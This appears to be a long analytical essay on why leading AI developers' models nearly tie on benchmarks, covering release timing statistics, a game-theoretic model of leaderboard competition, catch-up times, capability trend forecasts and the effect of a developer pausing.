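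Near-ties also occur when scores are far from perfect. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks agents on 122 long professional tasks. Models from Google, Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI take the first four places and are within four tasks of each other, although none of them solves half of the tasks. Despite the similar scores, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 21.5 million tokens, more than four times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Each model ran in a different harness, so we can't attribute that difference to the models alone.

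Models with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to someone who has to pay for the code or maintain it. In Snorkel AI's code-quality benchmark, agents keep extending the same code, which is tested at 196 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 63 checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra passed 62 by the measure in the table, but GPT-6 Astra's code was less than half as verbose (0.158 against 0.376 on Snorkel AI's scale). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 at about a quarter of the cost, using a lower reasoning setting.

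The spreadsheet test, published on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, separates the three companies' models by about 15 points. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so an independent replication would be useful. Together, these results suggest that models can nearly tie without a ceiling on scores, and that removing a ceiling does not always reveal a large gap. The companies' ranking also changes from test to test, which is consistent with their models having different strengths, though the comparisons involve different generations of models.

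### What outsiders can learn about architecture

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including its size and how its parts connect. Developers have many choices even within the Transformer design. One is to use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Krakauer lists such designs among the innovations that defined models from April 2024 onwards.

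Outsiders can inspect the architecture of open-weight models. On a leaderboard of 349 open models, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than two with different architectures, after accounting for developer, size and accuracy. Some of that difference may come from training data, which models with the same architecture often share. Accurate models with different architectures also made many of the same errors.

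Models with the same architecture can have quite different strengths. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share a base model, but when Song and colleagues tested them on judging whether molecules satisfy a standard rule for oral drugs, R1 scored 100% and V3.1 scored 65%. They attribute R1's higher score to reasoning. Benchmark profiles therefore can't prove whether two models share an architecture.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their leading models, and Kim and colleagues had no consistent architecture data for the second leaderboard, which includes many closed models. Relationships between models can also remain hidden. On that leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

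Tieman and Markou's comparison of texts doesn't require access to a model's internals, but it measures patterns in the output, which also depend on training, instructions and settings. It therefore cannot be used to reconstruct the underlying network. For open models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, researchers can test whether different architectures reached the same coding score. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can say how different the architectures of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were.

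## Why the releases fall within days of each other

Leading developers now release models so often that some launches will fall in the same week even if nobody plans it. Close release dates are evidence of strategy only if they occur more often than expected by chance.

### How often chance produces a close pair

Suppose five developers each release a model every eight weeks on average, at random times and independently of one another. In the six days around any one release (three before and three after), the other four developers make 4 × 6/56 = 0.43 releases on average, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.43), or 35%. For seven days on either side, the average is 4 × 14/56 = 1 and the probability is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

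The real pace has been slightly faster. From the start of 2025 to 13 August 2026, Epoch AI's list of models shows 16 release days for OpenAI, 13 for Anthropic, 18 for Google, and 8 each for xAI and DeepSeek. A day on which a developer released several models counts once. The total is 63, an average of one every 47 days per developer.

The table compares the actual release dates with what chance would produce. The lower expected figure applies if each developer releases at random times, and the higher one if each spaces its releases evenly.

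| Period | Release days | Rival within 3 days | Expected by chance | Rival within 7 days | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 14 | 15–16 | 32 | 25–28 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 26 | 18 | 12–13 | 19 | 19–21 |
| Both | 63 | 32 | 28–30 | 51 | 45–49 |

Over the whole period there were slightly more close pairs than expected, but the excess is too small to mean much, because chance alone would typically move a count like 32 by at least four in either direction. The excess is also inconsistent between years, appearing only in the seven-day count in 2025 and only in the three-day count in 2026. The 2026 figure of 18 is the most suggestive in the table, but it comes from only 26 release days.

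The five same-day launches by rivals may not have been deliberate, since developers tend to release on the same weekdays. None of the 63 release days fell on a weekend, and 38 were Tuesdays or Thursdays. Developers with those habits would share a launch day about four times by chance.

The list dates xAI's Grok 3 to April 2025, although a beta version came out in February, and it leaves out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released the day after Gemini 3 Pro. With that model added, 34 of 64 release days had a rival release within three days, compared with about 29 expected from random timing. The list also includes small models that nobody would time against a rival's flagship. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone, 18 of 47 release days had a rival release within three days, compared with about 14 expected.

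As the number of developers grows, it becomes almost unavoidable that some releases fall within days of each other. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, counted at least one new coding model from a major developer in every week of the three months to late April 2026. With releases this frequent, anyone looking back will always find pairs that seem strikingly close.

The calculation doesn't show that developers ignore each other. A few could time their launches to coincide with a rival's while others wait to avoid one, and the effects would partly cancel out in the totals. Individual cases can provide more evidence of such timing.

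### How a developer can move a date

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the network, and a developer can stop at one of them or continue, so a model has no single natural completion date. The developer then needs time to run safety tests, try the model with customers and prepare the computers that will serve it. A developer can therefore move a launch by holding back a model that is ready, shipping an earlier checkpoint, or announcing a model before customers can use it.

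OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Kan and colleagues had by then been testing GPT-5.5 as outside users for a few weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before Anthropic's launch. Nothing suggests that OpenAI held the model back to wait for Anthropic, since outside testing is an ordinary reason for a delay.

Anthropic's version labels also suggest that it may have some flexibility over when it releases a finished model. In Epoch AI's records, the label for Claude Opus 4.5 is dated 1 November 2025, 23 days before its release. The gap was 14 days for Claude Haiku 4.5 and eight for Claude Opus 4, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released on the dates in their labels. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. If the label dates mark when models were finished, Opus 4.5 was ready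 before Google's launch. However, the dates may mean something else, and there is no evidence that Google's launch influenced when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

The option of shipping an earlier checkpoint matters more when releases are frequent. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between November 2025 and April 2026, and two of the four intervals lasted exactly 28 days. Kan and colleagues regard GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first real increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5, so the earlier releases in the series probably relied heavily on further training of existing models. A developer that works this way can release whatever improvement it has when a rival launches. No public document shows a developer choosing a particular checkpoint because a rival had launched.

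OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. An early announcement lets a company publish scores long before outsiders can check them. It also means that whether two models came out within days of each other can depend on whether one counts the announcement or the release.

Companies can often guess when a rival will launch. Kan and colleagues describe rumours in San Francisco before April 2026 about new base models at Anthropic and OpenAI, including their code names, Capybara and Spud. Outside testers also know about models weeks before release.

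Moving a launch by a few weeks makes little difference to measured performance. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so a three-week delay corresponds to about 0.8 points, less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. A long delay is riskier because the median stay at the top of the ECI is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

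Two developers that follow the same trend but launch eight weeks apart would differ by about 2 ECI points because one model is newer. That difference disappears if they launch in the same week, so comparing same-week releases makes rivals look slightly closer than comparing their models at random moments would.

### The cases with some evidence of intent

The release of GPT-5.2 is the best-documented reaction to a rival. On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. According to Fortune (2025), which relied on a report in The Information, he moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

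On launch day, an OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular." She said the company had been working on the model for many months and selected customers had already been testing it. However, the news report *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions that some employees had reportedly asked for a later release so they could improve the model further.

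Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could not have built a model like GPT-5.2 in ten days, but it could have decided in that time whether an almost finished model needed another month. The rivalry clearly affected how OpenAI used its staff and computers, and it may have brought the release date forward by some weeks. The scores were nearly tied again. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that both models scored 62 on a coding index by Artificial Analysis that averages three tests, and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60.

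ForkLog reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to release Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at the same time on Thursday 5 February 2026, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This suggests that Anthropic wanted to be first, but it does not explain why both companies had chosen that day. OpenAI had its own reason to release a coding model that week. It had launched its Codex application on Monday, and the new model was meant to make that application more capable, according to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*.

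The evidence is weaker for the first well-known pair, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The Decoder read Anthropic's release as preparation for GPT-5, but it inferred this from the timing. The evidence is weaker still for July 2026, when xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* notes that OpenAI's announcement singled out benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable model. OpenAI clearly chose which scores to present with a rival in mind, but that doesn't show how it chose the release date.

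### Competition as a game

Competition could bring developers' scores together even if it had no effect on their launch dates. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes this possibility with a mathematical game and examines data from a public leaderboard.

In the game, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and writing. A "production function" turns the investment into ability, and it can differ between developers because one may have better data or staff for a particular skill. Users then compare the models in pairs. Developer i tries to maximize this quantity:

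u_i = average over rivals j of Σ_k w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(total investment)

Here θ_ik is developer i's ability in capability k. The function σ turns a difference in ability into a probability of winning the comparison, which is 50% when the two models are equally able. The value of an improvement therefore depends on how strong the rivals are. The weight w_k is the share of comparisons that concern capability k, and c is the cost of the investment.

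Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and two equally weighted capabilities. Ability grows with the logarithm of investment, so each additional unit adds less. Developer A is four times as effective as B at turning investment into coding ability, and B has the same advantage in mathematics. At a cost of 1/18 per unit, one stable outcome is for A to invest one unit in coding and none in mathematics, and for B to do the opposite.

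Neither developer gains by changing its plan. A's coding ability is ln 2 = 0.69 and B's is 0, so A wins 2/3 of the coding comparisons. Investing slightly more in coding would raise A's payoff at a rate of 1/18 per unit, which only covers the cost. Investing in mathematics would return 1/36 per unit, because A is bad at mathematics.

If both developers were as good at each skill as A is at coding, the same formula would give a very different outcome:

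| Developers' strengths | A's ability in coding, mathematics | B's ability in coding, mathematics | Overall win rate of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each much better at one skill | 0.69, 0 | 0, 0.69 | 50% |
| Equally good at both | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.81, 0.81 | 50% |

Users who saw only the overall win rate could not tell whether the models had opposite capability profiles or identical ones. Developers with identical models spend two and a half times as much without either getting ahead, because each must defend both skills.

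Raman and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. When developers have identical production functions, there is a stable outcome in which their models are identical. Small differences between production functions lead to small differences between models if that outcome is robust. Lasting differences in developers' costs for each skill keep their models different.

Similar models can come from different methods, though. In another of their examples, the two developers' production functions are so different that they invest in opposite inputs. Even so, the first ends up with abilities of 0.022 and 0.326 and the second with 0.021 and 0.292, which are nearly the same proportions. This happens because the comparisons gave more weight to one capability, and each developer found its own way to supply it. A shared leaderboard can thus produce the similarity that the shared-advances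 explanation attributes to common methods.

For developers' overall skill levels to converge, returns must also diminish, so that the leader finds it harder to pull away, and a developer that trails in some skill must be able to improve it at a rate related to the size of its gap. Competition then gives the trailing developer a reason to catch up, and the gaps shrink towards zero. These conditions may not hold, for example if a developer lacks some input that money can't quickly buy.

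Some versions of the game never reach a stable outcome. If a tiny lead wins almost every comparison and investment is cheap enough, the developer behind always gains by overtaking the one in front. This resembles the frequent changes of lead since 2024, but the game has no release dates. All developers invest at the same moments, and none can wait for a rival or launch early. The game can therefore explain why developers reach similar levels, but not why they launch in the same week.

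### What the leaderboard data show

To compare the theory with practice, Raman and colleagues used LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Votes become ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead conventionally means winning about 64% of comparisons. The team used the eight of the site's 28 question categories that were available throughout the period, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

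**Scores moved closer together.** Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. Some narrowing would happen on any leaderboard that keeps adding models, because more entries fill the space behind the leader. But the number of developers with models within 100 points of the top also grew by a factor of 2.4, so the narrowing did not come only from a few companies releasing many versions.

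The developers' capability profiles stayed different. To isolate each profile, the team subtracted the developer's overall strength and each category's average from the ratings. If all developers were adopting one profile, the remainders would be more alike than random ones. Their average similarity was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 obtained by shuffling them among developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both relatively strong at following instructions and at long questions, while Google and Meta were both relatively strong at creative writing and conversations with several turns, and weaker at coding and mathematics. The similarity between OpenAI and Anthropic is notable because so many of the near-ties in coding are between their models.

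Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 kept the same sign in every quarter, so a relative strength never became a weakness or the reverse. Most of the others fluctuated around zero. If each developer had five successive top models with random strengths, only about 6 or 7 combinations would keep their sign, so some of these differences are probably real. The typical size of the differences grew at first but then declined.

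Developers tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind. The analysis covered 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model. It compared the improvement in each category with the old model's gap to the best rival. The estimated catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a developer that trailed by 10 points more in one category typically gained 4.8 points more there. The standard error was 0.117, which gives a plausible range of about 0.25 to 0.71 for the coefficient.

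Random error could create a false pattern of this kind, because a model that was unlucky in the votes would appear to lag and its successor would appear to catch up. To measure this effect, the team split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and calculated ratings from each. Error alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, far below the observed 0.48. The result also held when the team compared developers with the second-best rival (0.49) or looked only at 2025 (0.46) or 2026 (0.85).

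A further test by Raman and colleagues weakens the competitive interpretation. It separated a developer's own weakness from the strength of its best rival, and only the weakness mattered. If the old model was 10 points worse in a category, the new one was only about 3.6 points worse. But if the best rival was 10 points better, the new model was no better than it would otherwise have been (an estimated 0.8 points worse, well within the error). Developers may be fixing their weaknesses because those are the easiest things to improve, and would perhaps do so without any leaderboard.

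The two models released on 5 February 2026 show how one developer can catch up with another without their models becoming identical. Interconnects reported that GPT-5.3-Codex felt much more like Claude than earlier versions, which had regularly failed at basic operations such as creating a new branch in a project's version history. It still described GPT-5.3-Codex as slightly better at finding bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6 needed less detailed instructions for routine work. This is one user's experience, but it fits the pattern in the ratings.

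**Customers spread their use more widely across developers.** Raman and colleagues also examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. They measured the "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. It is 4 when four developers have equal shares, and close to 1 when one developer has nearly all the traffic. This number grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena received 70% of the traffic. Customers evidently found models other than the highest-rated one worth using, although price and availability also affect their choices.

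Raman and colleagues state that their results do not establish that leaderboards cause convergence, because competition and model development change together. Their ratings, including those for coding, are based on human preferences rather than software tests, so a 53% reduction in a ratings gap can't be converted into points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Training towards the same tests

Company spending gives more direct evidence that benchmarks guide development. Kan and colleagues write that all the major developers train towards prominent benchmarks during reinforcement learning. They report that Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 for science and mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and bought them from companies such as Mercor and Surge. Gemini 3 Pro then improved greatly on that test. They do not document the budget,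 but if the figure is right, Google was paying to improve on one particular kind of test.

AI developers may train for a benchmark because practice on obscure questions could improve a model's other abilities, or because executives want a single number to prove they are doing their job. Either motive would lead several companies towards the same test once it became famous. In coding, that test was SWE-bench Verified for a long time.

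In Raman and colleagues' game, giving a capability more weight makes improvement in it more valuable to every developer at once, so their scores on a newly prominent benchmark should rise together. The rapid rise on SWE-bench Pro fits this prediction, but a general improvement in coding ability could also explain it. Tracking the same models on a private coding test that no company advertises could help separate the two explanations. If developers were mainly training towards the public benchmark, their scores on the private test should rise more slowly and differ more from one another.

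## What convergence means for forecasting frontier progress

When several developers stay close together, it becomes easier to predict how good the best model will be than which company will build it. The time a rival needs to match the leader follows its own pattern. Forecasts often confuse these three things, so it helps to look at how regular each has been.

### The level, the leader and the catch-up time

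GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

Those figures count models rather than companies. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, only nine of the 17 new leaders came from a different developer than the model they replaced. OpenAI often overtook its own models. After GPT-4 lost the lead, OpenAI held it on 73% of days, Anthropic on 23% and Google on 4%. A forecaster who always named OpenAI would have been right on most days but would have missed every switch to a rival.

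Some leads are too small to trust. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 162.5 points, 0.8 more than GPT-5.5 Pro, but each model's 90% interval is about six points wide. Even past rankings can change when Epoch AI updates its data. Of the three leading models of February 2026, one edition ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, while the September edition ranks it behind both.

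In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the ECI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the leading models tied at 62, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The answer to a forecasting question about who leads can therefore depend on a reasoning setting that the question's author never specified.

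The frontier's level has been much more regular. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that have set records since September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year, and all 13 models are within 2.2 points of it, or about eight weeks of progress. Errors on future models will probably be larger, because the line was fitted to these 13. For a model that sets a record on 1 January 2027, the line gives 170 points, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

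The best score on a given date is usually a little below the line, because the last record was set some weeks earlier. Since September 2024, the leading model has been about a month old on an average day, which puts the expected best score about 1.2 points below the line.

The top score is easier to forecast than which developer will achieve it. Suppose two developers are about to release models with expected scores of 161 and 160, and each result has a standard deviation of 2 points. The second developer will score higher 36% of the time. But the higher of the two scores has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, less than either score alone, because one developer's good result can make up for the other's bad one.

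Catch-up times vary most of all. The table gives the time until another developer released a model with at least the same ECI score.

| Record-setting model | Released | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
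| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | none by 1 September | over 84 |

By September 2026, rivals had matched 16 of the 17 leading models since GPT-4, and the median catch-up time was about three months. That is longer than the median stay at the top because a leading model's own developer often replaces it first. Tiny differences in score can change the measured catch-up time. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days. If it had scored slightly higher, o3's catch-up time would have been 12 weeks instead of 31.

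### Trend rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year is more than double the 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 14-point and 16.4-point rates cover different periods, so the difference between them does not prove that progress has sped up again.

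A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the doubling time depends heavily on the year from which it is measured. METR published the doubling times below in January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The last column applies each rate to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

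| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | A 12-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 209 hours |

The fastest trend gives a forecast almost five times as long as the slowest. METR's tasks can't be used to determine which is right, because none is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

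When a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the method of analysis. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR excluded the publicly available tasks. When METR instead counted the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, because the better results made the fitted curve steeper.

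Estimates of doubling time are more robust in some respects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI models. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the 89-day doubling time may overstate how fast they can improve from here.

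### Turning a lag into a score gap

With a steady trend, a developer's lag converts directly into points:

gap = yearly rate × months behind / 12

A developer two months behind the leader trails by 2.5 points if scores rise 15 points a year, a rate between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's. The gap is 2.3 points at 14 points a year and 2.7 at 16.4. On METR's measure, the same two-month lag would make the leader's time horizon 1.4 times the follower's if horizons double every 131 days, and 1.6 times if they double every 89 days.

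Near a benchmark's ceiling, a gap like this can nearly disappear. If a 2.5-point advantage on the ECI corresponded to 0.25 logits on some test, the stronger model would lead by 6 points if the weaker model scored 50%, but by only 0.9 points if the weaker model scored 96%.

The same gap in ECI points also represents less time when progress is faster. In July 2023, Claude 2 trailed GPT-4 by 6.7 points, which was over 13 months of progress at the time's rate of 6 points a year. At 15 points a year, it would be a little over five months.

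A lag calculated this way describes a developer's position but poorly predicts when it will catch up. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, it led Anthropic's best public model by 5.8 points, or 4.6 months at the trend rate, but Anthropic passed it in 47 days. Developers advance in steps when they release models, and a company that seems far behind may have a stronger model that is not yet public.

### Five similar releases are not five confirmations

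If five developers release models in the same month and all five scores fall on the trend line, they are weaker evidence for the trend than five independent results would be. The developers use similar chips, data and methods, so whatever pushes one of them off the line is likely to push the others too.

Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That equals the variance from a smaller number of independent estimates:

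effective n = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five releases with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent releases. The table assumes that each release typically differs from the underlying trend by 2 ECI points.

| Correlation between developers | Effective number of releases | 90% interval for the trend's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | ±2.0 points |
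| 0.5 | 1.7 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | ±3.0 points |

A single release would give ±3.3 points, so at a correlation of 0.8 the other four add very little precision. More releases hardly help, because the effective number of independent releases can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25.

The value of 0.8 is an assumed correlation between the developers' departures from the forecast. Raw scores correlate more strongly because every developer improves over time, so using their correlation would exaggerate the problem.

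*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI and time horizons may both have sped up in 2024 because of a shared measurement flaw. Test designers choose tasks that can distinguish current models, so the tests change along with the models. If the essay is right, agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but those measures could also share flaws.

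Epoch AI's forecast interval covers uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of record-setting models around the trend line, but it assumes that the line continues. Nothing in the 13 models so far contradicts this, and whether one model was above or below the line hardly predicts where the next one was (a correlation of 0.03). However, past scatter can't show whether the trend will change later.

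A forecaster can allow for such a change by adding a scenario. Suppose the forecaster expects a score of 184 points on 1 January 2028 if the trend continues, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The 90% interval is then 180 to 188. The forecaster also assigns a 20% chance to a slowdown that halves every developer's progress during 2027, which would lower the expected score to 177. Including that scenario widens the interval to about 175 to 188. Almost all of the widening is at the lower end, and the number of developers on the trend line doesn't affect it.

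Limits on computing power could plausibly slow the leading developers at the same time. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. If reinforcement learning starts at 10% of a developer's training budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows threefold, it would take up the entire budget in just under two years. After that, it could grow only threefold a year. The leading developers all released their first reasoning models within six months of each other, so they could reach this limit at about the same time. A shortage of good training tasks would also affect them together.

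### If one developer pauses

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing AI development. The effect of one company pausing depends on what its rivals need from that company.

If rivals have the same inputs and make their own progress, a pause by the leading developer delays the frontier by about the rivals' lag. Suppose the leader stops for a year while its closest rival, two months behind, keeps improving by 15 points a year. The rival reaches the leader's old level after two months and is 12.5 points above it after 12 months. Without the pause, the leader would have been 15 points above that level, so the frontier is 2.5 points, or two months, behind where it would have been.

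If the rival depends on the leader, it also slows down. It may train on the leader's outputs, or rely on the leader to show which methods are worth trying. Let L be the rival's lag in months, T the length of the pause, and d the share of the rival's progress that disappears when the leader stops. As long as the rival still overtakes the leader's old level during the pause:

delay to the frontier = L + dT

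| Share of rival's progress lost | Frontier after 12 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | +12.5 points | 2 months |
| One third | +7.5 points | 6 months |
| Two thirds | +2.5 points | 10 months |

The dependent cases may be slightly too pessimistic, because the rival could keep learning from the leader's existing models until it caught up. That would cut the delay in the middle row from 6 months to about 5.3.

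In September 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points on the ECI, so a pause by Anthropic alone would have delayed the public frontier by about three weeks, assuming OpenAI's progress did not depend on Anthropic's. If both companies had paused, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have led with a score 5.1 points lower, a delay of about four months. That delay might have been considerably longer if Moonshot trained on the two American companies' model outputs, as both allege.

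This arithmetic applies to released models. A developer that stops releasing models but continues its research delays only public access to its newer models. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a rival may choose to slow down once it no longer fears being overtaken.

### When one developer does pull ahead

Developers' scores tend to converge, but GPT-4 is the clearest exception. Google's PaLM 2-L came out about nine weeks later, in May 2023, and scored 11 ECI points lower, a gap equal to nearly two years of progress at the rate of that period. PaLM 2-L's score is very uncertain because few benchmark results exist for it, but no rival matched GPT-4 for almost a year. A 2023 forecast that all developers would stay within three months of each other would have been badly wrong.

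Claude Mythos Preview looked like another such jump in April 2026. It scored 13 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and METR introduced its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the day it added the model to its chart. But an independent analysis estimated that Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks, or 1.3 to 2.5 ECI points.

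It is hard to say how quickly OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro immediately took the lead among public models on the ECI. But Epoch AI's September list omits Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 by then. On SWE-bench Verified, models that DeepSeek and xAI released in mid-August exceeded Mythos Preview's 93.9% in Vals AI's tests. This suggests that Mythos Preview's lead on this benchmark lasted no more than about four months, although memorized answers may have helped any of these models.

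A larger break could come from developers using AI to speed up their own research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

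Part of Anthropic's gain in public models came from catching up with the frontier. Between 29 September 2025 and 9 June 2026, its best public model rose by 15.5 ECI points while the frontier rose by 12.5. But METR's estimate also used models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

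If one developer moved at 30 points a year and its rivals stayed at 15, the gap would grow by 15 points in a year, ending the near-ties. The gap would not grow if rivals gained as much from their own models, and OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether rivals already have the same advantage as Anthropic.

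### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several 2025 predictions of very fast progress in coding came true late. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario appeared and 75% at the deadline, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Models passed 85% in April 2026, seven to eight months late.

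Time horizons followed a similar course. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months after the date he had considered possible.

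These forecasts missed by much more than the gap between the leading developers' scores. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, while the scenario's forecast was off by 10 points. The similarity of the developers' scores did not indicate that the forecast would miss.

Forecasts for 2026 also erred by underestimating progress. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown that had not clearly appeared by November. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the following 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

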